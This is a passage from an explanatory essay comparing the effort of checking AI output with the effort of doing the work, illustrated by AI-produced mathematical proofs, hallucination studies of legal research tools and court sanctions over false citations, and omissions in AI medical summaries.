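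By late November, mathematicians had confirmed or rejected few of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. An expert who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 14 years to read all 722. Some are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

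OpenAI hasn't fully explained why it left more than half of the results without Lean proofs. If formalisation were easy and reliable in every field, OpenAI would have had good reason to formalise all the results first. Some fields may lack the necessary definitions in Lean. Some of the proofs may also have gaps that stop anyone from formalising them, and in those cases the failed attempt is useful information.

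### How long does it take to check the statement?

Another OpenAI result gives the best evidence of what is left for people to check. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory can be made mathematically rigorous, which is the first half of another of the Clay Institute's problems. The prose version has 1,147 pages and the Lean version has about a million lines.

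Five outside physicists said on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose version. Nobody has published how many hours they spent. Checking the statement evidently didn't require following the whole argument, but it did require experts who knew what it means for such a theory to exist.

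The Riemann hypothesis should be easier to check in this way because its statement is much shorter. It says where the zeros of a particular function lie, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it in Lean. He admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, about as certain as the referees had been about Hales's proof.

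Reports differ on how far outsiders have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) said that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Both reports can be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs without errors.

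### Mathematics and the three views

Formal proofs are the strongest evidence so far that checking takes less work than doing. A Lean proof is a certificate that a computer can check, and AI systems can now produce such certificates for some results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Prose proofs can also take less work to check than to find. An expert might need weeks to read one but might have needed years to find it, so the checking ratio can be low. Unread manuscripts still pile up because AI systems produce them much faster than experts can read them. OpenAI's model, for example, spent the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's time on an average result.

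A person can answer for a formally proved result without redoing most of the work, as the Yang–Mills committee shows. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It was more cautious about the October manuscripts, many of which had no Lean proof. Without one, answering for a result still largely requires redoing the work, since a mathematician who wants to build on the result has to read the proof or trust somebody who has. Anyone who wants to learn the method has to read the proof even if a computer has checked it.

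Machines do more of the checking in mathematics than in any other kind of work, as the third view predicts, but the checker is a small program with fixed rules, not a second AI model. The mathematician in Information Age also asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Without an expert or a Lean proof, a reader can't tell whether that reply was right.

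Lean can't check whether a result is worth having either. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

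## Legal research tools: how often are they wrong, and in what way?

Legal research has no equivalent of Lean, so if a memo claims that a court decided something, somebody has to read the decision to check. As a partial remedy, companies that sell legal databases offer AI tools that answer lawyers' questions in prose and link their statements to real cases and statutes. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that have long dominated the American market, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examined that claim, among others, in what the researchers describe as the first systematic test of such tools.

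### How the tools find their sources

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, often by turning the question and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picking the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model then receives the question and the retrieved text and writes an answer. If asked for the year of an obscure case, the model can copy it from the case record instead of relying on what it learned in training, which may produce a plausible but wrong year.

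Either step can go wrong even when every link works. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The search probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which occurs nine times in a short document.

Searching by similarity is risky in law because a passage can be about the right subject and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a legal claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, date, type of court and stage of the proceedings. A Nevada ruling on lawyers' fees doesn't settle the matter in Ohio, and even in Nevada a later court may have overruled it.

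### How Magesh and colleagues marked the answers

The researchers put together 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy were about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

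They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 (without retrieval) between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. Thomson Reuters, the other dominant company, owns both Westlaw and Practical Law.

People marked each answer for correctness, and any false statement made it incorrect. If it was correct, they also marked whether its citations supported its main statements. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and well supported. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but falsely claims support. The two marks combine into three verdicts:

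- **Accurate:** the answer is correct and its citations support it.
- **Incomplete:** the tool refuses, gives an irrelevant answer, or gives a correct one without citations.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support it.

This definition of hallucination is much broader than "an invented case". It is also strict, since one false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. But an incomplete answer counts as correct if what it says is true. The study therefore combines checks on whether sources exist and whether they support the answer's claims, and mostly leaves out completeness.

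| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so retrieval seems to help. Overall, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so rarely gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and almost half of Practical Law's. Direct answers from Westlaw and Practical Law, both Thomson Reuters tools, weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

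To test the marking, a fourth person marked 48 of the answers again, with only the written criteria as a guide, and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters was good for a task like this (kappa = 0.77), but two people using the same criteria still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

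Length may explain part of the difference in error rates between the tools, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. If errors were spread evenly over the words, 350-word answers with Lexis+ AI's error rate per word would contain at least one error about 26% of the time. By this rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%, and longer answers also take more time to check.

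### Two wrong answers with real citations

In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a lender defrauded into making a loan does not get back part of what it lost when it takes over the property that secured the loan. The Court read the words "any part of the property" as referring to what the banks lost, not to the collateral. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the opposite conclusion. The case is real, is on the right subject, and contains the phrase the tool relied on. A checker who searched the judgment for "any part" would find it, and would have to read the rest of the sentence to discover the error.

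In the second example, Lexis+ AI explained when police may search a car for a driver's identity documents. It presented a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Someone who follows the citation will find a real decision about the same rule, and has to read far enough to see that the court abandons it.

Legal databases put warning symbols on overruled cases, but a case without a warning can still describe law that no longer applies. In response to a test question about abortion law, Lexis+ AI linked to a case with a positive status symbol. The case was still valid, but the answer relied on its description of an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

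Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out those with a warning. If so, someone who checks an answer by going through its citations would never check the statements most likely to be false.

### Where the errors came from

The researchers inferred likely causes by comparing the retrieved documents with the answers. The table shows what share of each tool's hallucinated answers each cause contributed to. An answer can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

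| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Errors with different causes probably take different amounts of time to find. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". A criminal lawyer would notice this almost at once. In another answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital content they created in the game Second Life. The tool cited the right passage, but the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. To find that mistake, a checker has to read the passage closely enough to separate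 the court's own views from those it reports. Since 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved reasoning errors, they may have been slower to check as well as more common, although the study didn't measure checking time.

### Disputes about the figures

Both companies disputed the findings, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on LLRX. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate of hallucination. The commentary quotes a blog's response that the vendors have not published their internal data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests used easier questions or a narrower definition of hallucination.

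A fairer complaint is that the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guidance articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and so was bound to struggle with questions about case law. But Thomson Reuters marketed it for general legal research and had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the researchers released their first results, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

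Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools are wrong in everyday use. They chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and only the vendors know what lawyers normally ask. But the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, and hallucinations remained common on general research questions, so trick questions don't explain the result.

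*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about checking legal citations, has the same problem where it cites the study for "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The source is real and the numbers are right, but those percentages count every false or unsupported answer, and most of the errors described above involve no fabricated citation.

### What has replaced these figures?

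The 17% and 33% figures describe products from spring 2024 that are now out of date. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. No study has repeated Magesh and colleagues' test on these newer products.

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Vals AI tested three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025, and lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%.

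The AI products scored 78–81% on accuracy alone, but this doesn't mean a fifth of their answers were wrong. An answer with a minor factual error could still earn two of the three points if its conclusion was right, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have called it hallucinated. The lawyers also lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, and they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

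One question was about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took it to be about real estate. A reader who checked only whether the cited provisions existed might never notice that mistake. The markers could check the answers more easily because they had reference answers and didn't need to research the law.

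Vals AI's published results include neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

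A randomised trial better shows what happens when people work with these tools. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2026), 127 law students each did six tasks, such as writing a memo or an email to a client. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with a RAG tool called Vincent AI, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). An earlier version of the paper reports productivity gains of about 38–115% with Vincent and 34–140% with o1-preview on five of the six tasks.

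According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students' work in a trial contained hallucinations at about the same rate with Vincent as without AI, so people make such mistakes too, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The trial doesn't show how often the tools themselves were wrong, because students could correct errors before handing in their work. Both tools also date from 2024.

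### A 2026 test of Westlaw and Lexis

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, on a narrower task. Their tools for surveying the law of all fifty states at once were given 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. The researchers' baseline of answering "yes" to every question scored 50%.

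Westlaw's tool mostly erred by reporting provisions that don't exist, while Lexis's mostly missed ones that do. Westlaw's found 91% of the existing provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's found only 29%, and 31% of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, one question asked whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw's tool listed it as having one and cited unrelated sections. Alabama does have one, but Lexis's tool left it off the list. A checker can catch the Alaska error by opening the cited sections, but catching the Alabama error requires searching Alabama's law, because the tool gave no citation to check.

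The researchers calculated these percentages by comparing the tools' answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, which takes a team more than six months each year but still had gaps. It listed ten states with programs or laws to help unemployed people start businesses, and the researchers found five more. Correcting for such gaps raised the measured accuracy of STARA, a tool that some of the researchers had helped build, from 83% to 92%, but they didn't make the same correction for Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools. The results are weak evidence of how well either company's products answer ordinary research questions.

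### *United States v. Farris*

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes the same kinds of error in practice, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. The defender gives the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that the cited case didn't support.

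The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with such errors in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. The defendant was appealing the longer sentence he had received for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

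Every authority in question was real, but three quotations didn't appear in the sources the brief cited for them, and the judges couldn't find similar words anywhere else. The brief also misstated two decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did strike down an increase, but because of how the lower court had counted the participants. The brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant in that case had supervised anyone, although he had admitted that he did.

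All of the cited sources existed, so checking only for their existence would have caught none of these errors. A text search of each source, which a computer could run, would have exposed the three false quotations within minutes. Finding the two misstated decisions required reading them. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't properly checked the draft, and the court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It held that citing real authorities was no excuse, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning about tools from trusted providers. The case shows that CoCounsel, a newer product than those in the study, can still make such mistakes, but one case can't show how often.

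### When the cited cases are real

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) suggests that language models tend to answer even when no option is right, which may explain why a legal research tool would cite the wrong case instead of reporting that it found nothing. Each of the 5,314 test items was a court-opinion passage citing a case, from which Demir had removed the description of what that case decided. Six models had to choose the right description from five, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. The models still chose a wrong description in 38–86% of those items.

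Jev, the automated judge that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that included the right description, compared with less than 8% for each of the language models. Most of the models were small or cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so the best current models may do better.

Invented cases still occur. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. The tracker includes only errors that someone noticed, and invented cases are easier to notice than misread ones. Misread cases may well therefore make up a larger share of all errors than of those on the list.

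Tools that link to a database should cite invented cases less often, so checking only that each case exists should catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a firm's memos contain twenty wrong citations, ten to invented cases and ten to real cases that the memos misstate. Checking that every case exists finds half of the errors. If the firm switches to a tool that cites only real cases but misstates them just as often, ten errors remain, and the same check finds none of them.

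## Checking legal citations: what are the steps, how long do they take and who pays?

A full check of a legal citation has five steps. The checker confirms that the case exists, that any quotation from it is exact, that the decision supports the point it is cited for, that it is still good law, and that it carries authority in the dispute. Software can do some of these steps in seconds, but the rest require reading.

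### One citation, step by step

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a brief that discussed section 349 of New York's General Business Law and cited a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* at "908 F.3d 49 (D.C. Cir. 2018)". This means volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter* (third series), page 49, with the court and year in brackets.

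Looking up that citation takes seconds and leads to the middle of *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal in a different court, so the checker has to compare the name as well as the number. Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free lookup tool, which Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The tool takes one citation at a time, but a version for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A case that the tool doesn't find may still exist, because some decisions are available only in paid databases.

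The second step is to compare any quotation with the original. Another filing by the same lawyer attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known ruling about invented cases, but the words came from an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. A text search of the ruling shows within seconds that they don't appear in it.

The third step is to check that the case supports the point it is cited for. The lawyer defended his citation with a search result for a real case of almost the same name, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.* Even if this was the case he meant, a checker would have to read it to discover that it concerns credit reporting and never mentions section 349.

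In the fourth step, the checker uses a citator, a database that lists later decisions that cite a case and marks the ones that overturned or weakened it. The best known are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A warning symbol appears at once, but it may concern a part of the decision that the brief doesn't rely on, so the checker has to read the later case too. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

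Finally, the checker asks whether the court has authority over the legal question. A federal trial court in Washington has no power to settle New York state law, and Failla thought this alone should have made a lawyer hesitate. The lawyer had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein* case, from New York's highest court, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. Software can pick out the court's name from the citation, but somebody has to know what the dispute is about to say whether the decision governs it.

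### An illustration with 60 citations

Hicks lists what catches each kind of mistake but not how long each check takes. The times can't be worked out from fee awards either, because those cover much more than checking. The times below are therefore assumptions, for a brief that cites 60 cases and quotes 30 of them.

| Step | Assumed time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists and the name matches | 1 minute each | 1 hour |
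| The quotation is exact | 2 minutes for each of 30 | 1 hour |
| The decision supports the point | 12 minutes each | 12 hours |
| It is still good law | 1 minute each, plus 15 for each of 10 warnings | 3.5 hours |
| The court's authority applies | 1 minute each | 1 hour |

The checks take 18.5 hours in total, including 14.5 hours of reading. Software that did the lookups, text searches and citator queries instantly would save only three hours.

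If writing the brief by hand takes 40 hours, including the same 12 hours of reading, the checking ratio is 0.46, or 0.39 with the software. If each case takes 30 minutes to read instead of 12, writing and checking each take 18 hours longer, and the ratio without the software rises to 0.63. These figures exclude the time needed to search for cases that the brief should have cited but didn't.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

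Steven Feldman, the lawyer with the *Himmelstein* citation, represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in the trademark case. On 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 didn't exist, and several real ones didn't contain the words he attributed to them.

Feldman told the court that he ran some of the brief's arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI functions, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time to go.

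Feldman also suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had invented the citations and Feldman had failed to verify them. Because his account was so unreliable, the case is weak evidence of how well such tools check citations, but it is better evidence that the errors were easy to find. Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. MacMull counted at least 13 cases that didn't exist and eight with false quotations. On the assumptions in the table, two hours of lookups and text searches would have exposed them all.

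Feldman didn't withdraw the brief. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, his reply contained the false *Mata* quotation, and the *Himmelstein* citation followed a month later. On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments. She stressed that Feldman had kept filing false citations after repeated warnings, so a single careless brief would probably have had milder consequences. But she added that even if his whole story were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he hadn't read.

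In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had exposed him. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), that lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, and Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, these figures imply about 73 hours of work. Those hours include investigating the misconduct and preparing the fee application, so they don't show how long it took to check the citations.

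### How one false citation became fourteen

The errors were harder to find in an Illinois case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. After a jury returned a $24 million verdict against the authority, its lawyers filed a brief with 58 citations. The other side could not find one of the cited cases and said so. The authority's law firm apologised, and its lead lawyer argued that this was only one citation out of 58.

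The plaintiffs' lawyers then read the other cases. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that they found fourteen instances where a cited case didn't support the point, and that the judge called these "examples of non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings". The lawyer who drafted the passage had used ChatGPT, and knew that other partners would review her work. They reviewed it, but nobody did the third step, and the lead lawyer hadn't thought that his final review included reading the cases.

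In December 2025 the judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lead lawyer $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The judge objected most to what the lawyers did after they'd had time to discover and disclose the full extent of the errors. Checking only whether the cited cases existed would have supported the lawyers' claim that just one citation was false.

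### Who pays for the check?

The rules make whoever files a document responsible for checking its citations. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over filings with more than two dozen false citations and misstated facts. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that the court said no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". This applies whether the citation came from AI or from any other source, such as a junior's memo. Florida's new rule seems less demanding. The passage quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires lawyers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but doesn't mention reading them.

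When the filing lawyer skips the check, the other side has to do it and may not get its money back. ABA Journal's *Some law firms reap fees for opponents' AI errors* reports that several firms in Puerto Rico asked for nearly $88,000 over motions with at least 55 defective citations and got $24,492, or at most $445 per citation. An Oregon appeals court awarded $8,044 over six fake citations, or about $1,340 each, according to Mealey's' *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026). A California court refused to award any fees because the opposing lawyer hadn't noticed the errors. The Seventh Circuit criticised a lawyer for missing an opponent's false citations but, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), did not impose a duty to look for them.

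The client can lose the most. Affable lost its case because of its lawyer's conduct, and its remaining remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

A lawyer who considered only money might confirm that every case exists but not read any of them. At $575 an hour, the full 18.5-hour check in the illustration costs about $10,600. If the only risk were a bill like Feldman's, skipping the check would save money on average as long as the chance of paying that bill was below about 27%. The first step, confirming that the cases exist, costs $575, so it is worth doing if it reduces the chance of such a bill by at least 1.5 percentage points.

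This calculation leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation and the risk of losing the right to practise. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports on the suspension of a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones, but she had also made false statements to a judge and committed other misconduct.

### What Charlotin's database can show

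Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, tracks court decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material. His database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to that point. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

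Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline. Delay may explain part of it, because a court can take months to rule on a false citation and the ruling may take even longer to reach him. There is some evidence against his explanation. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. At that rate, a 60-citation brief would contain about four invented ones. But GPT-5.1 is no longer new, and many lawyers use paid tools.

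The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. A case appears only if somebody notices the error and a court mentions it in a decision, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Coverage also varies by country. In June, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that 1,116 of the 1,600 cases then listed came from the United States, where court records are easier to get.

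Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That seems right for errors that courts notice, since American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, but it may not be right for subtler errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a company's count of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresented cases. Looking up a case would show whether it exists, and a text search would catch a false quotation, but finding a misrepresentation requires reading the case, so it is easier to miss.

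### How good are automated citation checkers?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI models can check citations. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and planted errors in them. Together with some AI-written statements about cases, these excerpts made up 1,300 test items. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, got the best result.

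| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a checker with access to Westlaw or Lexis might do much better. The agent also found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had missed, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d".

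Catching 84% of misrepresented cases is impressive, but not enough for a lawyer, who must not file any. If a brief misrepresents six cases and the agent's misses are independent, the agent has a 35% chance of catching all six. These percentages also don't show how often the agent raised false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. Liu and colleagues tested general AI models from 2025, not the citation checkers sold to lawyers, so the results don't show how well those products work.

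Judging whether a case supports a claim is also harder than checking that the case exists. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI model's verdicts on 148 legal claims (supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited) with those of two people with legal training. The model's verdict matched theirs exactly only 45.8% of the time (kappa = 0.275). Often the model and the people agreed that the support was inadequate but disagreed about how, which matters less if a person will read the case anyway. The sample also had equal numbers of claims for each of the model's verdicts, so agreement on an ordinary memo could be quite different.

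Charlotin has built his own checker, but he told the news agency AFP that he can't guarantee it makes no mistakes. AFP's report, carried by The Straits Times, also describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

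### Legal citations and the three views

Checking for invented cases and false quotations takes less work than doing the original work, since lookups and text searches can expose them in a couple of hours. Fully checking a brief's citations probably takes less work too, but still about half as much as the original work, on the illustration's assumptions.

The courts agree with Yuvaraj that a lawyer must check everything, and the Sixth Circuit's rule makes the slowest step compulsory. That alone doesn't bring the checking ratio to 1, but the five steps don't cover everything a careful lawyer checks. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, which only someone who knows the law and the client's case would notice.

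Machine checking is most useful to people who have no duty to read every case, such as court staff who screen filings or opponents who are deciding which citations to look at first. It can also find errors that a tired lawyer would miss, but under the Sixth Circuit's rule the lawyer who signs the brief must still read all 60 cases.

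## Medical summaries: can a summary be checked without reading the record?

Omissions in medical documents, as in legal briefs, are hard to find unless the reader already knows what should be there. Checking one common kind of medical document is therefore very different from checking another.

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note of the visit, which the clinician edits and signs. The clinician can check the draft from memory because they were there, usually minutes earlier. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of three commercial scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. The doctor who took the call would know that no examination took place. Memory also helps clinicians catch omissions. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical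 notes*, clinicians gave missing details as one reason for editing drafts, along with transcription errors and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker.

A summary of a patient's record condenses what many people wrote over days or years. The doctor reading it may be taking over the patient and may never have seen the record. That doctor can't check the summary from memory, and reading the whole record is the work the summary was supposed to save.

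### A summary with three errors

Suppose an AI system writes this summary when Mr Hale leaves hospital:

> Mr Hale, 71, came in with pneumonia. His chest X-ray showed shadowing at the base of the right lung and a small amount of fluid around it. He improved on antibiotics. He goes home on doxycycline for three more days and his usual bisoprolol, 5 mg once a day.

In the record, the dose of bisoprolol (a heart drug) is 2.5 mg, and the X-ray report doesn't mention fluid. The summary leaves out that penicillin once made his face swell, which a nurse recorded in a note the night he arrived.

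To check the dose, a reader opens the medication chart, which takes less than a minute. To check the fluid, they open the X-ray report, then search the record for "fluid" and "effusion", the medical term, in case another scan showed some. Both checks start from words in the summary, but nothing there leads to the nurse's note. A reader could therefore check every statement in the summary and still give Mr Hale a penicillin for his next infection.

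A careful doctor would probably catch this omission, because doctors know to ask about allergies. A checklist of standard headings makes such gaps quick to find. But it doesn't help with missing information that fits under no heading, such as a radiologist's advice to repeat the X-ray in six weeks to rule out a tumour. Somebody has to go through the record to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing of this kind.

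*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 hospital stays, with an average of about 580 sentences of notes each. At 15 words a sentence and 250 words a minute, reading the notes for an average stay would take about 35 minutes. Writing a discharge summary by hand takes 15–30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

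The checking ratio therefore depends on who does the checking. Suppose a doctor who treated Mr Hale needs 20 minutes to write the summary and five to check a draft from memory, a ratio of 0.25. A doctor new to the case must first spend 35 minutes reading the record, so writing the summary takes 55 minutes and checking it fully takes 40, a ratio of 0.73. Apart from the number of sentences, these inputs are rough assumptions, and some records are much shorter. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of about seven minutes to read a simulated primary care record that GPT-4 summarised in 16 seconds.

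### Errors in AI notes of consultations

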